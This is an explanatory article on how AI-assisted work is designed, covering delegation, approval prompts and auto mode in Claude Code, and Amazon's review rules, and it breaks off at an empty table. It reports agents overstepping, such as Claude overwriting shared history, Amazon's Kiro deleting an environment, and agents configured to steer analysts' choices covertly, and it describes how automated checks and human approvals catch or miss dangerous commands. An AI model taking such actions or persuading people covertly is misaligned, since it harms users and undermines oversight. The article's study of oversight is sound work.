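# How the Design of AI-Assisted Work Affects Human Judgement and Institutional Learning

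## What is at stake when people hand work to AI

The design of AI-assisted work is how an organisation divides a task between its staff and an AI system, and where a person decides or checks something before work continues. It became a practical question for most offices when large language models arrived. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to write, code and analyse on request. Chat assistants use them to answer one message at a time. Newer products, called agents, carry out many steps in a row with little supervision, so a person can use one sentence to hand over a job that would once have taken days. Research on the design of such work draws on decades of studies of automation in aircraft and chemical plants, and on recent experiments with office workers.

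A usage pattern is the way a person and an AI system divide a task. In delegation, the person hands the whole task to the AI and accepts the result with little or no involvement along the way. In iterative use, the person works with the AI in several rounds and makes decisions, corrects the work or asks questions between rounds.

Suppose an analyst at a lender has to report on whether a retail chain can repay its debts. If she delegates the report to an AI, she uploads the accounts, asks for six pages with a recommendation, checks the result for obvious slips and sends it on. She decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result, but the AI decides everything in between, such as which years to compare, whether to count store leases as debt, and whether last year's fall in profit was a one-off. Unless she looks for these decisions, she will not know that they had to be made. She learns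 the conclusion and that the AI can produce this kind of report.

If she works iteratively, she might start by asking the AI which ratios lenders use for retailers, then choose two and calculate them herself. She asks for a draft of the section on debt, notices that it leaves out the leases, and corrects it. She asks why profit fell and finds that the AI's explanation does not match the notes to the accounts. This takes an afternoon instead of twenty minutes. By the end she has made a dozen decisions, learned that some were wrong, and can defend the recommendation when a colleague challenges it.

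*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on generative AI and human capability, points out that a good strategy draft can come from reworking the AI's proposals or from accepting its first response. A manager may see no difference between the two drafts. Delegating a subtask can extend what a person is able to do, and the time saved can be useful. The review is concerned about delegation that systematically replaces the exercise of abilities the person or the firm still needs, not about delegation in itself.

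### Learning and performance

The analyst learns by doing the work because she has to try something and then sees the consequences. To choose a ratio, she has to recall what she knows about retailers. When a figure looks odd, she has to find out why, and she is likely to remember the answer because she needed it.

Psychologists distinguish this lasting change, which they call learning, from performance, what an observer can measure during practice. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, reviewed research on physical skills and verbal memory and concluded that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning, since people can learn without visibly improving and can visibly improve without learning much. Bjork (1999) had already described some training conditions that produce rapid progress during practice but poor retention or poor transfer to related tasks, and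 others that seem to slow learners down but produce more lasting learning. Spacing practice over days is a standard example of the slower kind. Learners are poor judges of how much they have learned because they tend to treat their own smooth performance as evidence of learning.

AI help can improve performance immediately, so it is an obvious candidate for the same trap. Riva and colleagues describe experiments by Liu and colleagues in which 1,222 participants solved short arithmetic and reading problems. When the experimenters withdrew the AI after about ten minutes, people who had used it solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had never had it, especially if they had asked for answers rather than hints. Riva and colleagues acknowledge that irritation at losing the tool may explain part of the drop, and nobody knows how long the drop lasts. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues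 studied workers attempting skills that were new to them and compared the AI to an exoskeleton, because it increased what the workers could do while they used it but left them with little or no knowledge afterwards.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, mainly in industrial process control, such as running a chemical plant. She argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate every task they can. The operator is left with the tasks that were too hard to automate, and must also monitor the system and take over when it fails.

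Those cases call for more skill than routine running did, and the operator now has less of it. Manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose faults both fade without use. People build that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, and can recall it quickly only if they use it often. Watching the display is a poor substitute for this practice, because nobody can pay close attention for long to a screen where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors never get. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

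The analyst is in a similar position if routine reports go through without her and she takes over only for the company with the strange balance sheet. Monitoring is harder for her than for the plant operator because AI produces so much output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company, which develops the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is also supervisory work.

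It is unclear how far the older findings apply to generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that researchers established the classic effects of automation only in trained operators working in bounded domains. Generative AI gives finished work in almost any field to people with no training in the task, who have less skill than a pilot to lose or to fall back on.

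### Three outcomes

An arrangement of work can do well on one measure and badly on another, so it helps to fix three outcomes from the start.

- Errors in the work now are the mistakes in what the organisation actually uses or sends out, whoever made them. Many come from overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Researchers in aviation and medicine call this automation bias.
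- Unassisted performance is how well a person does the task when the AI is not available.
- Institutional learning is the growth of knowledge that an organisation keeps in its people, routines and records and can use after staff or tools change.

The analyst's discovery about the leases can affect all of these, but not automatically. Correcting the draft removes an error from this report. If she would catch the same omission next year without help, her unassisted performance has improved. The lender retains the knowledge only if she adds it to a checklist or teaches it to a colleague before she leaves. Conversely, a firm that delegates all its reports to AI but keeps a careful log of the AI's recurring mistakes may learn a good deal while its analysts get worse at analysis.

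Riva and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. They suggest measuring the reliability of what people and AI produce together, what individuals retain and which errors they can spot alone, and whether knowledge passes between teams and survives staff turnover. Most of the evidence they found covers individuals over periods of minutes to weeks, and claims about organisations are largely inferred from this evidence.

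People can perform poorly without assistance for two reasons. Deskilling is losing a skill one already had. This happened to Bainbridge's experienced operators, and it may have happened to endoscopists whose detection of precancerous growths without AI fell after they began using it routinely. Never-skilling is failing to acquire the skill. This is the danger for the operators' successors, and for the developers in one trial who learned a new programming library with AI help and then scored about 50% on a quiz, against 67% for those who learned it without. The difference affects the remedy, because someone who has lost a skill can probably refresh it, while someone who never had it may not recognise a bad answer.

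Letting existing skills lapse and not learning new ones can both begin as sensible decisions about time. In *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), practitioners described putting less effort into maintaining skills such as proofreading and summarising, often because they felt proficient enough already. Others had stopped trying to learn new skills because they lacked time or thought the AI was better. Employers and clients expected practitioners to produce more because they had the tools.

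### How people divide work with Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, is the most detailed public record of how common these patterns are. Its researchers sort conversations into five interaction types. They class directive use and feedback loops as automation, in which Claude completes the task with little input from the user, and task iteration, validation and learning as augmentation, in which the user stays more involved. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the index's March edition, gives the shares for February 2026 separately for users who had signed up at least six months earlier and for newer users.

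| Interaction type | What the user does | Newer users | Long-standing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Gives an instruction and takes the result | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | Hands over the task, then sends back brief corrections | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | Develops the work with Claude over several rounds | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check work | 4.4% | 5.6% |
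| Learning | Asks for explanations | 21.3% | 24.7% |

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), Claude sorts the conversations by answering the researchers' set questions about anonymised transcripts. The labels therefore describe only what happened in the conversation. A user who gives one instruction and then spends an hour checking the answer on paper still counts as directive.

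In the Claude chat product, augmentation made up 53% of conversations in February 2026 and automation 44%, according to Business Data Solutions. Appel and colleagues put the directive share alone at 27% in January 2025, 39% that August and 32% in November. Automation exceeded augmentation only in the August sample, so these figures do not clearly show a steady shift towards delegation in chat.

Businesses and developers also use Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. Automation was still dominant in API traffic in November 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that automation's share of this traffic fell sharply by February, but that API workflows remain far more likely to be directive than chat conversations. Drafting cold sales emails and monitoring financial markets were among the uses that at least doubled their share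 over those months, and a company can run both without anyone reading each exchange.

Long-standing users delegate less and succeed more often, in 73.1% of conversations compared with 66.7% for newer users. The gap shrank to about 3 percentage points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and was about 4 points with further controls for model, country and type of use. The remaining gap may come from practice, but it may also exist because early adopters were more technical, or because people who got poor results stopped using Claude and dropped out of the data. Anthropic also notes that the sample week coincided with Super Bowl advertisements that brought in many first-time users. Success here is Claude's own assessment of the conversation, which at most measures the quality of the immediate work.

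How people work with AI seems to depend as much on the product as on the person. In a later edition of the index, Anthropic compared its chat and office products with Claude Code, its programming agent. When people used the chat and office products to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation took 13 exchanges. For similar requests in Claude Code, the median session contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions more often run on stronger models, but Claude still had more autonomy in Claude Code when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model.

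The same edition linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users. About 68% said they learn more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill. That caution is worth taking seriously because people readily mistake smooth performance for learning, as Soderstrom and Bjork's review describes.

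### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a task chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. The paper also introduced the terms "centaur" and "cyborg" for two ways of working with AI.

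Steven Randazzo and colleagues, a team that shares members with the earlier one, then examined how 244 BCG consultants approached such a task. Walsh describes the set-up in *3 ways to use AI*. The consultants received interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company and had to write a memo advising its chief executive which brand to invest in. They had access to a platform running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could use however they liked. The researchers scored each memo for correctness and persuasiveness, recorded every interaction with the AI, and interviewed participants afterwards.

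*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, sorts consultants into three groups by whether the consultant or the AI decided what to do and how to do it. Cyborgs, 60% of the total, decided what to do but let the AI shape much of how they did it as they exchanged drafts and objections with it. Centaurs, 14%, made both decisions themselves and used the AI for specific help. One of them asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel. Self-automators, 27%, left both decisions to the AI, typically by pasting all the data into one or two prompts, and 44% of them changed nothing in the AI's output.

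*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that centaurs were the most accurate, and that both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. The cyborgs' lower accuracy suggests that iterative use does not ensure good judgement. Some of them asked the AI to check its own work and were persuaded by its confident defence of a wrong answer.

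The researchers concluded that centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem, cyborgs got better at working with AI but gained little expertise in the subject, and self-automators did neither. These conclusions are less well supported than the accuracy scores. Neither Walsh nor Candelon and colleagues mention testing what the consultants could do afterwards without the AI, and one task leaves little time to build or lose expertise. The consultants also chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they already knew more.

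*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), a study with similar categories, has the same problem. It scored people on the gap between the probabilities they gave and what then happened, so lower scores are better. The 24 "automators" averaged 10.4, which was better than people working without AI but much worse than the AI models on their own, at 5.5. The cyborgs averaged 3.8, but there were only nine of them, and they also scored higher on intellectual humility than the other forecasters who used AI. Their advantage may have come as much from the kind of people they were as from how they worked.

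## Approving each step or approving the plan: Claude Code

The BCG consultants chose when to step in. Software can instead be designed to pause at set points until somebody approves the next step. This arrangement, called staged approval, has been the usual safeguard in coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's own computer. Claude Code is the best-documented case. Anthropic has published how often Claude Code's users give approval at different points, and in 2026 it replaced most of the pauses with an automated check.

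### How the agent works and where it can stop

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks Claude Code to fix a checkout page that rejects some valid postcodes. The agent searches the project for the code that handles postcodes, reads a few files, changes a line and runs the shop's automated tests. One test fails, so it reads the error message, changes another line and runs the tests again before reporting back. At each step the language model writes a request, such as a file to read or a command to run. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. A command is a text instruction to the computer, and it can do nearly anything the developer could do at the same keyboard, including deleting files or altering the database that customers are using.

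Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the person wrote one prompt and Claude then took around ten actions on average, occasionally more than a hundred.

Claude Code can ask the developer to approve each command before it runs. It can also write a plan of what it will change and how, and wait for agreement before it edits anything. Or the developer can let it work and then review the finished change, usually as a "diff", a display of the lines added and removed. Amazon's sign-off rule for AI-assisted code relies on this kind of review. This review comes too late if a command has already deleted something, and the deletion may leave no trace in the code. A sensible plan can still leave open which commands the agent will use to carry it out.

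Users choose among these arrangements with a setting. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. "Accept edits" mode lets it change files freely but still asks about most other commands. Plan mode lets it explore a project before changing it. "Bypass permissions" mode removes nearly all the stops, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place.

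### Command prompts and approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts and attributed it to approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless steps.

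The 97% approval rate does not prove fatigue, because most commands in a coding session are routine and a developer who read every prompt carefully would also approve nearly all of them. If one command in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had avoided some prompts by writing a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For instance, a rule that permits any Python script permits anything that can be written in Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

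Developers report the same drift. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee felt that careful checking defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, about 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The researchers advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the person may be tired.

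Even an attentive reader can learn little from many approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, concludes that plans and diffs give the reviewer the most information, while the most common prompt in commercial products, a raw command on a single line, gives very little.

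Care in reviewing code does not carry over to approving actions either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to tell from chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. Warning staff about the risks may therefore do little to make them review prompts more carefully.

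### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Neither approval rates nor surveys can show how many dangerous commands people miss, because nobody knows how many they saw. Anthropic therefore ran a study in which it planted dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

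Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

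| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The published figures are consistent, since 143 − 6 and 937 − 800 each give 137 commands that both caught. Another 110 got past both.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. If either the person or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

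Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. Approval fatigue is the most likely explanation for the testers' decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people rather than the same person early and late in a session. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see the command. If people who approved prompts quickly also reached more of them, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

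Fatigue within a session also cannot explain most of the misses, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may have brought a habit of clicking to approve from their ordinary work, failed to recognise the danger, or seen no reason to care.

### How far the result carries over to real work

A developer about to run a command on her company's database has a reason to read it that the testers lacked, because they had nothing to lose. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they pay less attention in a controlled environment, and 31% of those surveyed said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for developers handling live systems, but it may be about right for the long stretches of routine work in which most prompts appear.

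The experiment also used plainly dangerous commands, which suit an automated check, whereas real cases are often ambiguous. For its earlier post, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, mostly while trying to be helpful, and found that the check it used at the time missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it should overwrite the project's shared history. A developer who reads the prompt knows what she meant, which is an advantage the experiment could not reveal. Anthropic wrote at the time that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression".

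A check can also achieve a high detection rate by blocking many harmless commands. The experiment's published results do not include data on false alarms, but in the earlier tests the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It is therefore unlikely to have reached 89% by blocking commands indiscriminately.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, built the check and commissioned the experiment. It also gains if customers let the agent run for longer, and it advertises that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes. Evidence from other sources is therefore valuable, though Anthropic's stake in the result doesn't make the counts wrong.

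Some evidence comes from real use, though again from Anthropic. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These people were doing their own work, which answers the objection about stakes. But they had also chosen their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual group may have included riskier tasks. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure the rate of harm across all use.

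People were much better reviewers in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

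Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money involved. Suspicious actions came up constantly instead of once in a long session, and the study took only about 11 minutes. The two experiments also tested for different problems, since buying an unrequested lounge pass is overstepping but not dangerous. Still, the result suggests that poor detection comes partly from how products present approval requests, rather than from a fixed limit on human attention.

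Results from Yan's other groups suggest that asking less often may not solve the problem. When a model let eight actions through and left participants to decide on ten, they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than people who saw all 18. Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who saw everything. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone, so these results do not refute the fatigue explanation. But people who see fewer prompts won't necessarily examine each one more closely, and may assume that the system has already dealt with anything bad.

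### Why people reject plans

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to commands, as one would expect. A plan is written for a person to read, and it comes up once, while commands come up dozens of times. It also covers the decisions that users regard as theirs. Anthropic estimated from an analysis of 400,000 sessions that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

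The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed mostly stepped in over the same matters. About 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

However, people can reject a plan without finding an error in it. The developer at the online shop might turn down a sound plan because she prefers a smaller change, or because reading it made her realise that she wanted something else. Such rejections are useful, since changing direction is easier before the work than after it, but they reflect taste or purpose. Nobody has repeated the 1,053-tester experiment with plans by planting a bad one and counting who noticed. Without such a test, we cannot tell from the rejection rates of 39% and 3% how much better people are at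 catching mistakes in plans.

The closest evidence is mixed. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, with different levels of involvement in planning and execution. Taking part helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes as the agent worked. But it did not make them better at judging when to trust the result, perhaps because a wrong plan could look plausible. In some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse.

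People may also agree to a plan without using much of their own judgement. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options, and the researchers had secretly instructed the agent to argue for one option picked at random.

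The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued against it, and in 6% when the agent agreed. Yet 52% of those who answered the closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

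UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the experiment covered one task and that the researchers had configured the agents to take sides. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. Even so, the experiment raises the concern that a person approving plans can make every important decision in a session while mostly ratifying the agent's view.

None of these studies measured what people could do afterwards without the agent. A developer probably learns more from comparing a plan with her own idea of the solution than from clicking "yes" on a command, but that is a guess. Many developers seem not to rely on supervising an agent as a way to learn. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

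There is even less evidence about what organisations retain. Only 20% of the developers in the same survey log or audit what their agents do. When nobody keeps or reviews such records, the reason for refusing a command or rejecting a plan probably stays with the person who made the decision.

### Approving automatically and interrupting more

A developer can supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting, as well as by approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. It was published in February, when Claude Code still requested approval for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around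 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, a rising rate of automatic approval does not mean people have stopped paying attention.

Part of the rise in interruptions may come from the loss of approval prompts. A user in Manual mode can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but once the prompts are gone, interrupting is the only way to object. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's defaults pushed new users towards approving each action.

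Users also rarely interrupt the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. With a typical session of four turns, interrupting 9% of turns means about one interruption every three sessions.

The most common reason for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. These interruptions are signs that the person is following the work, which matters for its quality, but they are weak evidence that anyone would notice a destructive command in time.

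Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Answering such a question is more like approving a plan than approving a single command, because it concerns the direction of the work.

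Anthropic uses these findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument bears on legal duties of oversight such as those in the EU AI Act. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the low detection rate in the later experiment supports its argument. It remains doubtful whether watching works better. A median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which anyone can follow, but the very longest ran for more than 45 minutes.

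Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way because developers can test the result before releasing it. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly or in a different way.

### Automated checks become the default

Auto mode began as a preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and became available to all users of Claude Code on 10 July. Its check reads the user's messages and the actions that Claude proposes. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations from the check so that they cannot sway its decision. Edits to files inside the project skip the check, because the developer can review and reverse them later.

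When the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. According to the current documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for everyone who works in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a developer outside Anthropic, preferred this to constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that auto mode had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

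The change then spread beyond programming. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The figures it had published in August came only from Claude Code, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Some mistakes in other work can't be undone, such as an email that a client has already read.

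Some users keep more control over what Claude sends to other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineering manager at the health company Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks reviews of colleagues' code himself before Claude sends them.

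Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when his work touches live systems and verifies each action by hand.

This leaves people with the rare and consequential approvals, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described were left with the faults that the automation could not handle. To follow the advice, a developer has to notice that a session has become high-stakes, change the setting, and then read commands more carefully than the testers did. The developer has to do this after weeks of the software handling nearly all the commands.

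## Senior sign-off on AI-assisted code: Amazon

A Claude Code user approves the work of an agent she instructed herself. A company can also require a more experienced colleague to approve her change before it reaches customers. In March 2026, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that Amazon was imposing this requirement on junior and mid-level engineers who used AI, but Amazon says it did not.

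### The outages and the briefing note

On 2 March, Amazon's site showed shoppers the wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports that this caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, the site and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not pay or see prices, and Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders. The company blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", a release of new code to its live systems.

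Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, devoted the weekly operations meeting on 10 March to the outages. The Financial Times saw the briefing note, which mentioned a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that single faults had done widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the newspaper, Treadwell added in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also relays the Financial Times's claim that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

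Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the incidents under review involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the scale of the damage to systems that let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI were false.

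The two accounts of AI's role conflict less than they appear to. The note was about a pattern that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon counted outages from a single week. "AI-assisted change" is also a broader category than "AI-written code", since it can include code an engineer typed herself after getting bad advice from a chatbot.

The accounts of the sign-off rule, however, contradict each other. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'Proceed with caution'* that Amazon also denied to Fortune that it had such a rule. Treadwell may have described a plan that the company then dropped or narrowed, but no public evidence settles the matter.

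### The rules Amazon adopted

Two other measures are better documented. One is a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report about internal documents, says engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. Canadian Occupational Safety adds that changes also had to pass automated reliability checks. The reset applied to any change to these systems, whether or not AI had helped write it, so it is compatible with Amazon's denial.

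The other measure followed an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. Customers in one region lost a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours. An earlier Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, says the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said its new safeguards included "mandatory peer review for production access". That requirement is the only two-person rule from these months that the company has confirmed in its own name.

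Amazon does not appear to have published results for either measure, such as outage rates before and after or the number of faulty changes that reviewers stopped. Even if outages fell during the reset, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the reviewers, because Amazon introduced the documentation and automated checks alongside the reviews.

If Amazon's account is right, a rule limited to AI-written code would have prevented none of the March outages. Under a rule for all AI-assisted changes, a senior colleague might have caught the wiki mistake, but only if the engineer's change went through review, she mentioned where the advice came from, and the colleague knew that the page was out of date. Limiting how far one mistake can spread would have reduced the damage whether or not anyone noticed it.

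### Code review as a filter and as teaching

Before a change is added to a team's shared code, its author usually submits it as a pull request, which shows the altered lines and a description. A colleague comments on particular lines, and the author revises the change until the colleague approves it. The rule that the Financial Times described would have set how senior that colleague had to be.

According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft found that the main motive for review was catching defects, but that spreading knowledge and keeping team members aware of each other's work were equally important outcomes.

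Suppose a junior engineer at an online shop changes the product page so that it fetches the latest price every time someone opens it. The code works and passes its tests, but a senior reviewer knows that the pricing system can't handle so many requests during a sale. If she writes "use the stored price", she fixes this one error. If she also explains why and links to the report on the last time the pricing system failed, her colleague has a good chance of avoiding the problem next time without her help. She also learns from the review that the product page is changing. An engineer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) described reviewing in roughly this way, with short comments and links to documentation or a useful answer online.

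A sign-off rule guarantees that someone approved the code, but not that they explained their decision. A tired reviewer can click "approve" on a pull request as easily as on a command, and can reject it without saying what was wrong.

### Reviewing when AI writes the code

The fullest evidence on how AI has changed code review comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). Bird also co-wrote the 2013 study. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen because they did a lot of reviews, and then surveyed 2,590 people there in July and August 2026. Respondents who had worked before AI-assisted coding compared review then and now. The table leaves out neutral answers.

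| Change since AI-assisted coding began | Agreed | Said the opposite |
|---|---|---|
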